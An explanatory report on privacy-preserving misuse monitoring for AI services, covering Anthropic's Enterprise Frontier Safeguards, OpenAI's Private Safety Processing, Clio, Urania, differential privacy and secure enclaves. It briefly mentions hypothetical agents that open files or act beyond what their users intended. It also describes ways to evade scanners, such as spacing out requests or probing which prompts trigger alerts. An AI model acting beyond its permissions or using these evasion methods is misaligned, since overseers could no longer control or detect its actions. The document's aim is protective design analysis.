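Anthropic argued in June that it needed stored text to detect misuse, yet for nearly three months before the beta, some customers could use its most capable public models without that storage. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had found these organisations eligible, that its real-time classifiers kept running, and that it could withdraw the concession at any time. But if several months without stored text was tolerable for a well-known bank, the original rule probably applied to more customers than it had to.

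### A letter's path through Anthropic's system

Suppose the hospital qualifies for EFS and its agent asks Fable to draft a letter. Accounts of the beta, along with Anthropic's announcement, suggest that the following happens:

1. The agent's software sends the prompt through the Messages API, the usual channel between a customer's program and Claude. Real-time classifiers check the request on its own, and Claude returns a draft.
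2. The service writes an encrypted record to storage in the hospital's own cloud account and deletes its temporary copy. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
3. The record stays there for 30 days. The hospital sets the access rules and holds the encryption keys.
4. Software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. It looks for signs of cyber or biological weapons work, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
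5. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that this alert gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses.
6. The hospital's security staff collect the alert and can feed it into the system they use for other security alerts. Anthropic gets an alert as well, but cannot open the transcripts.
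7. The hospital's staff investigate, decide what to do and report back to Anthropic.

Where the scanning happens depends on where the hospital buys Claude. Pogorelec reports that if the hospital uses Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays within that company's systems. If the hospital uses Anthropic's own platform, some text may have to leave the hospital's cloud account. Anthropic warns customers that their cloud company may charge "egress" fees for moving data out.

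Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic, and "occasional" could mean anything from hourly to weekly. Scans at long intervals may be enough to uncover a slow campaign, but real-time classifiers are needed to stop an agent while it is copying a database.

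The 30-day storage period also limits what a scan can find. In September, Help Net Security pointed out that an attacker might evade the system by spacing out requests, and that Anthropic had not stated how much traffic the scans would cover. For example, if an attack takes 12 requests and the scanner needs to see five of them together to recognise it, an attacker who sends one a day will have all 12 in storage by the twelfth day. If the attacker sends one every ten days, storage will never hold more than three or four at once, though the attack will take 110 days. The scanner could still recognise many of these slower attacks if it kept a short note about each suspicious request after the text is deleted.

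### Can the hospital read its own safety records?

Reports of the beta appear to conflict on whether the customer's staff can read flagged transcripts. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews them. Exame, which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly.

Exame's version is probably right about the stored records, since it comes from the documentation. But both accounts can be true if the team reviews a different copy. The hospital's software sent the prompt and received the response, so it can save both. When a Safety Case arrives with a transcript's identifier, the staff can look up the exchange in the hospital's own log.

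If the hospital keeps no log of its own, or its log lacks matching identifiers, it could receive an alert about a transcript that none of its staff can open. To use EFS properly, it would probably need two copies of every letter for 30 days, only one of which people can read.

The hospital holds the keys to records it cannot read, so there must be some further protection beneath its encryption. One possible reason is that the records include the model's reasoning, which AI companies often hide from customers to make their models harder to copy. The hospital can still withdraw its keys to lock the scanner out. Anthropic also explains, in its general description of customer-managed keys, that the customer's cloud company logs every operation Anthropic performs with them. The hospital could therefore see when something used its keys, but not what the scanner was looking for.

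### OpenAI's version

Private Safety Processing takes a similar approach. Under ZDR, the hospital would keep the text on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on the hospital's behalf, encrypted with the hospital's keys. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of those keys. Automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions.

When they find one, the hospital receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to show OpenAI.

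| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, for text in OpenAI's storage |
| Storage period | 30 days | Not stated |
| Scans | "Occasional 15-minute scans" | Automated, at unstated intervals |
| What the customer receives | Category, status and transcript identifiers | The full alert |
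| What the provider receives | An alert and monitoring metadata | Category and severity |
| Stage | Public beta from 23 November 2026 | Tests with early customers in August 2026 |

The last column has gaps because OpenAI's August announcement gives few technical details. This makes it hard to judge how the scanner reaches text on a customer's own servers, or what would stop a customer from deleting the incriminating parts first. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, when it also planned to start the rollout.

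An alert this short can't reveal much by itself. If there are ten categories and four levels of severity, there are 40 possible alerts, so each alert conveys about 5.3 bits of information (log₂ 40). A 2,000-character letter, at eight bits per character, takes up 16,000 bits. No single alert could reveal a patient's diagnosis to anyone outside the hospital unless someone had designed a category for it.

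A series of alerts could reveal more, since each also has a time and an account. OpenAI might learn from repeated "biological" alerts that a hospital's laboratory is studying a dangerous infection. Someone could also change what the scanner looks for. A rule that flagged complaints about OpenAI would produce an alert as short as one about cyberattacks, and the customer might not know that the rule existed. Critics of Apple's photo scanning also objected that it could be changed to look for other material.

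Customer-held keys keep people from reading the stored copy of a conversation, but the model still needs readable text to write an answer, and the scanner needs it to find a pattern. OpenAI is separately testing "private inference", which would hide the text from the company even during processing.

### Gaps in the coverage

Neither system covers consumer plans, so a doctor who pastes a patient's details into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account gets none of these protections, whatever agreement the hospital has signed.

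According to Exame, EFS covers requests through the Messages API but does not automatically extend to files uploaded through the Files API, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores the agent's session. Under Anthropic's general rules, published before the beta, batch data is kept for 29 days, uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set, and agent sessions until the customer deletes them.

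A programmer could easily use a feature outside the ZDR agreement by accident. Under an ordinary agreement, Anthropic does not block these features, and data sent through them is no longer covered. If someone at the hospital changed the agent to upload records as files, the letters would keep arriving and nobody would notice. For organisations under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Anthropic has a stricter arrangement that rejects most requests using a feature outside the agreement and returns an error. This arrangement does not require immediate deletion, but the error would let the hospital find the mistake on the first day.

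Images of suspected child abuse are an exception that customers can't opt out of. US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. AWS may also store and review such images on Bedrock. This matters for the hospital because a children's ward may have legitimate medical photographs that a classifier flags, and someone outside the hospital would then look at them.

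In Anthropic's September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are also three separate options. A hospital could truthfully tell its patients that it uses EFS without turning on all three, so a patient who wants to know who can read her letter would have to ask about each.

### When nobody at the provider can check the flag

If the provider's staff can't see the content, they can't tell a real attack from a false alarm. OpenAI could suspend the hospital over an alert labelled "cyber, high severity" when the agent had only summarised a memo about last year's ransomware attack. OpenAI says the customer can appeal and share the relevant text. That is reasonable, but an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to get its service back, though one with nothing urgent at stake can refuse. The hospital could black out the patients' names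 first, or ask for a neutral reviewer, much as the appeals court wanted for the lawyer's emails in Baltimore.

Under EFS, the provider also can't improve the detector in the usual way, by training its classifiers on the content, so it depends on what customers report back. Those reports may be biased. If customers mark 95% of alerts as false, the detector may be poor, busy security teams may be closing alerts without looking, or some customers may prefer not to admit what they found. Anthropic couldn't tell which from the 95% figure alone.

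The customer may even be the wrongdoer. How much this matters depends on who within the customer is to blame:

- If a thief has stolen the hospital's key, the hospital is a victim and has every reason to investigate. EFS should work well here, and may work better than review by Anthropic, because the hospital knows which of its staff were on duty.
- If one employee misuses the model, the hospital's security team can usually be trusted to act, provided that the employee isn't on the team.
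- If the hospital's management is responsible, the alert goes to the people it is about. They can explain it away, and they also learn that someone has noticed.

The last case is worse when someone set up the company to misuse the model. Its owners could send variations of a request and see which ones produced a Safety Case, until they learned how to avoid one.

The main reply is that such a company should not get EFS. Anthropic offers it only to eligible organisations, and other customers who want the Fable models remain under the 30-day rule, with its approved reviewers. Anthropic also gets its own alert and can still enforce its usage policy. These are good reasons to think the risk is small among banks and hospitals. But much of the system's safety depends on choosing customers carefully, and it would weaken if Anthropic relaxed its requirements to win more business.

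### Who pays, and who takes the blame

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, for reading and writing data, and for use of the keys. Turow told Metz that he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" next to customers' other cloud costs. A rough estimate supports him. If a customer makes 10 million requests in 30 days and each record takes up 100 kilobytes, the records total one terabyte. Storing them costs about $20 a month at two cents per gigabyte, a typical monthly price for cloud storage. Repeated scans would add to the cost, but probably not enough to matter to a large company.

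Staff cost far more. At ten minutes per alert, 30 alerts would take five hours a day, including weekends. A bank with a round-the-clock security team could handle that. A small hospital might have only one person, who already looks after the firewalls, so alerts that arrive on Friday evening might not be read until Monday.

The customer also takes on responsibility. Once the hospital has been alerted that its agent is opening files it shouldn't, it can no longer tell its regulator that it didn't know, and Anthropic can point out that it sent the alert. Some large customers asked for this arrangement and would rather take on the responsibility than have an outsider read their conversations. Help Net Security notes, however, that the hundred or so companies that advised Anthropic were large buyers who had volunteered, so their preferences are weak evidence of what a small hospital would want.

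### Taking the companies' word

The hospital can check for itself that records appear in its storage, that its key log shows each use, and that the alerts contain no patient text. It has no comparable way to check that the service deletes its temporary copies, that staff can't look at text during processing, or that the scanner sends Anthropic nothing beyond the alert. For these privacy claims, it relies on the contract and the company's assurances.

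Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems such designs still face. Updates are a problem for a scanner that has to keep up with new attacks, because a check on one version of the program provides no assurance about the next.

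The companies' claims about detection are even harder to check than their claims about privacy. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, nor do the press reports on the November beta. The closest published figures come from the simulation by Brown and colleagues, and there is no particular reason to expect a commercial system to match them.

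Customers see how each alert turns out, so they could report only the number of alerts and the number they confirmed. Anthropic could then publish totals without exposing any text, but these would leave out the attacks that the scanner missed.

Testers could estimate what share of attacks a scanner catches by sending staged ones through the account of a customer who had agreed to it. If the scanner caught 40 out of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The testers would write every prompt themselves, so they wouldn't need anyone's private conversations. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried.

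## Can patterns in millions of conversations be studied without people reading them?

The scanners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems look for kinds of misuse chosen in advance. Providers also want to learn about uses that nobody thought of. Several companies do this by having a language model read conversations and showing analysts only what large groups of conversations have in common. Having staff read a large sample would expose users, and people send far more messages each day than any team could read.

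### How Clio works

The best-documented of these systems is Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another program turns each short description of the user's request into an embedding and groups the descriptions that have similar meanings. A large sample can produce thousands of groups.
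3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A more capable model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. It also has instructions to leave out private details.
5. A model checks the finished summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts browse them on a map.

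Suppose a doctor uses her own Claude account to write to a named patient in a named village about his HIV test. The first stage might reduce this to "draft a letter to a patient about test results". That description joins hundreds of similar ones, and the analyst sees a group with a title like "Write medical correspondence". The first stage should remove the name, the village and the disease, and the later stages are there to remove anything it misses.

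Anthropic's definition of private information also covers details that point to a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

### What the 2024 tests found

To measure accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. A second set of similar size covered harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, the kind of conversation that matters most to a safety monitor, and Clio's accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which may also have made the test conversations worse.

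Real conversations are messier than artificial ones, so Anthropic's staff also had to check Clio by reading 200 real ones beside its summaries. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary omitted some of the topics.

The privacy audit used 5,000 real conversations. A model scored text at several stages from 1, for text that identifies one person, to 5, for text that identifies nobody. A score of 3, which Anthropic considers acceptable, means that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. No group summary scored 3 or below.

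That result depends on how accurate the scoring model was. The model judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic made the private examples by adding invented details to clean summaries, and a real leak might be harder to spot.

Clio also found three cases of organised abuse. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. None of the keyword conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, so checking them one at a time would not have flagged any. Staff investigated and removed the accounts.

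Anthropic runs Clio differently when it looks for abuse. It leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff see these results, and some of them may then read flagged conversations. The clean privacy audit therefore applies to the research version of Clio, not the one that caught the spammers. Anthropic's promise in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations also applies to the research version.

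Anthropic may not always need to drop the protections so early. A group with many accounts would meet a minimum size, so an analyst could have noticed the keyword group in the protected version and then asked a gatekeeper to identify only the accounts in it. There might have been too few resellers for this to work.

Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitors. Anthropic compared how often its misuse classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying a model found them. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, as well as Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their creatures' combat statistics. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider whose staff can't read flagged conversations could use this method to find which subjects set off false alarms.

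### Clio since 2024

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun letting outside researchers design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, none of them from business customers. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only group descriptions and totals. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people had given Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

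Before releasing anything, Anthropic's staff read every group description. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly ones that showed how users had got around safeguards. When they find misuse in a study, Anthropic passes the group-level data to its Safeguards team.

Asking good questions was hard in the pilot because nobody could compare the answers with the conversations. The researchers practised on WildChat, the public collection, where they could do so. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading groups on Claude's traffic.

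Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains some of the errors. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong with all of them, even the ordinary ones. The instructions for naming groups also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group in which Claude merely agreed with users might get the label "uncritical sycophancy". To estimate how common a harm is, Anthropic advises researchers to count with fixed categories instead of these groups. A monitor can still use the groups as leads for further investigation.

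### Safeguards without a guarantee

People have tested Clio's safeguards and found few leaks, but nobody has proved a limit on what could leak. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a formal guarantee is difficult to give for a system that produces rich descriptions in words. Most of the safeguards rely on a model following instructions to leave out private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Urania* (2025) that the same instructions may work less well with a future model. Several stages could also miss the same detail, such as a nickname that only a person's neighbours would recognise.

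In the best recent test, Anthropic gave the data from the pilot to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify someone. They could not identify any user, but they did link one group to a popular open-source program because the group's description repeated phrases distinctive of that program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The test is good evidence about this release and about intruders who only read what Anthropic publishes.

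In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio and showed that a more active, hostile outsider could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial conversations targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice, partly because it doesn't announce which weeks a study covers until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details earlier.

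The experiment shows that all the safeguards can fail at once. It is much weaker evidence of how likely that is on the live system, because the researchers did not attack that system and their success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Kairouz also helped create Urania, a rival to Clio that, unlike Clio, has a mathematical guarantee.

### Planting secrets to count leaks

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured leaks by planting secrets, called canaries, in conversations and searching for them in the published summaries. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. Each conversation was a single message with a 60% chance of containing a canary. The canaries were invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases. A program sorted the conversations into 54 groups and wrote a summary of each group. Mehta counted a leak only if a canary appeared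 in a summary word for word.

The summaries leaked at least one canary from 50 of the 52 groups that contained them (96.2%), but only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked overall (2.8%). The two rates differ so much because each summary quoted very little of its group.

These summaries quoted users' messages as examples, which Clio's instructions are meant to prevent, so the 96.2% measures the risk of quoting rather than Clio's leak rate. Mehta also describes summaries that avoid copying users' sentences by listing only common keywords, but gives no leak rate for them.

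Mehta then added two defences. The program published only groups of at least 25 conversations, and it deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a US postcode or a canary. Leaks fell to zero, though Mehta did not test the two defences separately. The result is weak evidence that real secrets would be protected, because the deletion rules included patterns written for the canaries, and real secrets don't follow a known pattern. The rules would miss a description such as "the only female surgeon in the town", a weakness Mehta acknowledges.

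The defences also reduced the number of published groups by 41%, from 54 to 32. The 22 groups removed by the minimum size had contained only 136 of the 1,835 canaries (about 7%), so they probably contained a similar share of the conversations. Losing these small groups is a serious drawback for a monitor, because a new kind of misuse is likely to start as a small group.

One person could write all the conversations needed to meet a minimum of 25. Clio reduces this risk by also counting accounts.

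### A limit that can be proved

Even plain totals can reveal something about one person. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The tool hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of certainty by adding randomness to the result. Its definition is:

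Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x is a set of conversations, and x′ is the same set with one conversation added or removed. M is the method that produces the published result, and E is any set of possible results. The formula requires every result to be almost as likely without a given conversation as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often close to zero. If ε is 0.1, one conversation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. The factor rises to 2.72 if ε is 1 and to 148 if ε is 5.

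A program can publish a count under this rule by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. When one record can change the count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. The table applies this to counts of an AI agent's unauthorised actions in a large group of hospitals and on a single ward.

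| | Hospital group | One ward |
|---|---|---|
| All actions by the agent | 50,000 | 20 |
| Unauthorised actions | 400 | 2 |
| True rate | 0.8% | 10% |
| Typical shift from the noise | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rate after a shift of that size | 0.797% or 0.803% | 3% or 17% |

The noise makes no practical difference to the hospital group's result, but it is large enough to hide the ward's. A ward with no unauthorised actions would show a count of two or more about 7% of the time, so among 1,000 such wards, about 70 would look at least as bad as the one with the real problem.

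The hospital also has to add more noise to protect people instead of single actions. If one doctor could be responsible for ten of the agent's actions, hiding her contribution at the same ε would take ten times as much noise, with a typical shift of 14.

### Writing summaries from keywords

It is easy to add noise to a number, but there is no obvious way to add it to a sentence. Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, solves this by writing each summary from noisy counts of keywords:

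1. A model summarises each conversation, and another program turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
2. A differentially private program chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips the group if the noisy size is too small.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The list comes either from public conversations or from a differentially private search of the private ones.
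5. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
6. A model writes the group's summary from those keywords alone.

Urania differs most from Clio in its last step, where a model writes the summary without being given any conversations. Processing a differentially private result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the processing uses no other private data. Mistakes by the model or in its instructions can therefore make the summary worse without exposing anyone's text.

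Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that they built because Anthropic had not published Clio's code. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The table gives each setting's total ε, which is the sum of the amounts used to choose keywords, form groups and count.

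| Liu and colleagues' label | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" setting to about 300 at "high". Between the "very low" and "low" settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but the share of topics preserved fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping leaves out certain kinds of conversation altogether, though they could not tell which. Someone using this method to monitor an AI system might therefore miss some kinds of conversation without knowing which.

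The guarantees are also weaker than their labels imply. Even at the "high" setting, the formula allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. At the "very low" setting, the limit is about 24 million times, which is almost no guarantee. These are worst cases, and actual leaks may be much smaller. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who has had 50 conversations with the chatbot gets less protection than someone who has had one.

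When a language model compared individual summaries, it chose Urania's over the other system's in 62% to 70% of cases. But both systems' summaries scored poorly when the model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Google has since used Urania on real prompts in a study of how people make and edit images with AI, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). The paper reports that an attack designed to detect whether a given conversation was in the data found little leakage. It also claims that the summaries won't contain private data even if the keywords do, which goes beyond what differential privacy guarantees. If thousands of people ask about one celebrity's illness and her name is on the keyword list, the name can pass through every step because its presence doesn't depend on any single conversation.

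*SHIP* (2026), which tests a newer method against Urania, observes that most earlier work releases a separate noisy count for each attribute. These counts don't show how attributes combine, so a hospital could learn how many unauthorised actions happened at night and how many happened on the psychiatric ward, but not how many happened on that ward at night.

### Why rare problems disappear

Better software might recover some of the lost topics, but it could not reliably reveal a single incident under a strict form of differential privacy, because the definition rules that out.

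Suppose the hospital wants an alarm that goes off 90% of the time when its records contain one unauthorised action, and so stays silent 10% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, removing that action from the records can raise the chance of silence to at most 2.72 × 10%, or about 27%. The alarm would therefore be useless, because it would go off at least about 73% of the time when the records contained no unauthorised action.

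Clio has a similar limit for a different reason. It looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Both methods therefore suit common problems, such as a new model version that makes agents open the wrong files more often. To find a single incident like the one with the salary file, the hospital needs a monitor that looks for individual misuse, and probably a person to read what it flags.

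### Removing names before people read

If people have to read conversations, a provider can try to remove identifying details first. OpenAI does this on a large scale, though to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to find misuse. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which could include sensitive personal information.

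IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives more detail from the same investigation. A contractor summarises what the user wanted, then criticises several possible answers and rates them from one to seven. Contractors don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which can include personal background and sometimes a location.

Each conversation first passes through Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI has also released for others to use. The filter replaces any text that looks like personal data with a general label. In an example from OpenAI's model card, a sentence with a man's name and street address becomes "private_person lives at private_address".

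OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. FriendliAI, which hosts the filter, says the filter may overlook unusual names, initials and identifiers specific to one field, and may do worse on text in languages other than English. These weaknesses would matter to a hospital, where staff often refer to patients by their initials or a record number.

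Even a very good filter can miss many identifying details when people share a lot of them. Suppose it catches 99% of these details, and a conversation contains 20. The chance that it catches them all is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such conversations would reach the reader with at least one identifying detail. Among 100,000 such conversations, that would be about 18,000.

What remains can still identify someone, as with the letters in which the hospital replaced names with codes. In a region of a million people, a disease that affects one person in 10,000 leaves about 100 candidates. Knowing the patient's sex leaves about 50, and knowing the decade of birth might leave six. If the conversation also mentions a job or a village, there may be only one. Mehta cites research on records of people's behaviour that similarly found that unusual combinations of details made it feasible to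 identify people even in altered data.

For this reason, the summary of past interactions in Project Lily is worrying. A filter may remove the name from today's question about a divorce, but the summary can still reveal that the user is a vet in a particular town. Clio separates people's conversations and blends them into groups, whereas Project Lily gives one reader several facts about the same person.

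According to Dima (2026), in *Ce se întâmplă cu conversațiile purtate cu ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes the filter as a way to reduce personal information, not to remove all of it. The company doesn't claim that the chats are anonymous. If users turn off the setting "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI doesn't use their new conversations for training. It also doesn't train on temporary chats, which it keeps for 30 days for safety checks and then deletes.

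However, the setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, many of whom may not know what it allows. A worker on the project told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might read their chats. Some had asked ChatGPT to keep a conversation confidential. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI did not answer directly when 404 Media asked whether it had ever explicitly told users about this kind of review. The company later pointed to a page on its website stating that people may review content to "improve model performance".

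Anthropic also has people review real conversations to improve its models. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that the company does this only for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

None of these accounts gives the share of filtered conversations that still contain personal details. OpenAI could measure it by planting invented details in test conversations, as Mehta did, and counting how many reach the reviewers. The test would need indirect clues as well as names and phone numbers, because the filter is most likely to miss the clues.

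Removing names also protects people less when the reader knows them. If the hospital's own staff review flagged letters, they may recognise a patient or colleague from details that wouldn't identify anyone to an outside contractor.

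## Can hardware and cryptography enforce the separation?

A filter that removes names, or a scanner that reports only a category of harm, protects the hospital's patients only if the provider runs it. A contract lets the hospital sue the provider, but it doesn't stop an engineer there from switching on extra logging to trace a fault.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's system for running AI on its servers, explains why such promises are hard to check. A new version of a service may log more than the old one without outsiders being able to tell. Even if the software is published, a user's device usually can't confirm that the server is running the published version. Administrators also get very broad access to the machines during an outage, and could accidentally copy user data while backing up a server.

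A court can also override a provider's promise of privacy. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a lawsuit with the New York Times. A provider that kept no readable copy of the chats could not have produced them.

End-to-end encryption can't solve this, because the model needs readable text. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can each replace part of the promise.

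### A prompt's journey through an enclave

If the provider ran its model in an enclave, a request for a letter would go roughly like this:

1. A program inside the enclave creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The chip signs an attestation that contains the public key and a hash of the program. Unlike the perceptual hashes that photo services use, this hash changes completely if someone alters a single character.
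3. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The hospital's software encrypts the prompt with the public key. The machines that route it to the enclave handle only scrambled text.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
6. The enclave encrypts the draft for the hospital and deletes its own copies.

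Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those as well as the main processor. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the same method can protect the model's weights. The weights arrive encrypted, the model's owner releases the key only after attestation, and the weights become readable only in the enclave's protected memory. A provider could then run its model on another company's machines without giving that company a readable copy.

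The program in the enclave must also have no other way to send text out. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and none of the remote-access tools that administrators normally use. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave. Each time a server restarts, it discards the encryption keys for its data storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

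The protection need not slow the system much. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs a small language model, Llama-3 8B, on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. For each request, the prototype's own checks added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computation time. That figure excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware, which the researchers measured separately.

An agent can leak data through its tool calls. If the hospital's agent searches the web from inside the enclave, the search terms leave the enclave, and they may include the name of a patient's rare disease. To prevent this, the enclave's program would have to restrict which tools the agent can use, or send every tool call back to the hospital to carry out.

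### Where a safety check can run

A misuse detector can run inside the enclave beside the model, where it can read the prompt and the draft. The attestation then also covers the detector, so the hospital can confirm which detector is running and what kinds of message it can send out. A suitable message would contain the category and severity, which OpenAI plans to receive from Private Safety Processing.

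This works well for a check on a single request. It is harder to combine with a search for patterns over time, because the strongest privacy designs remove the records and identifiers that such a search needs. Apple deletes each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that shows it is legitimate without linking it to anyone. If someone sent hundreds of variations of one dangerous prompt, a detector on Apple's servers could not easily tell that they came from the same person.

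A provider could restore the link by having the enclave store encrypted records and releasing the key only to an attested scanner. The hospital's records would then exist for weeks instead of seconds, and anyone who broke into the scanner's enclave could read all of them. A scanner that stored only embeddings or counts would expose less data in a breach but could miss more.

The enclave can also limit how many alerts leave, because a detector designed to leak data could encode it in harmless-looking alerts. With the 40 kinds of alert in the earlier example, copying out a 2,000-character letter would take about 3,000 alerts, or 300 days at ten alerts a day. But a single alert could reveal which of 40 diseases a patient has. A limit therefore protects long texts much better than single facts, and the hospital still needs someone to inspect the detector.

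### Who can check each service

*private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run private AI clouds. These clouds differ in how much an outsider can check.

Of the public efforts, Apple's goes furthest. Apple records the hash of every version of its server software in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in that log, so Apple can't secretly send one person's data to a special version. Apple also publishes the software. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check that the log is consistent, run a release on their own Mac and modify it to look for weaknesses. Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers work mainly with machine code. Their copy runs demonstration models.

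In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to rented servers in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the original requirements still apply, but these servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip called Titan instead of Apple's own chips. Apple still decides which software its customers' devices will trust. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. Apple also promised researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. Google Cloud says the two companies built open-source software for the layer that hosts Apple's programs, so that outsiders can check that layer too.

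Apple announced the extension before all of its protections were in place. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple planned to add them gradually during testing, so early users did not get every protection Apple had described.

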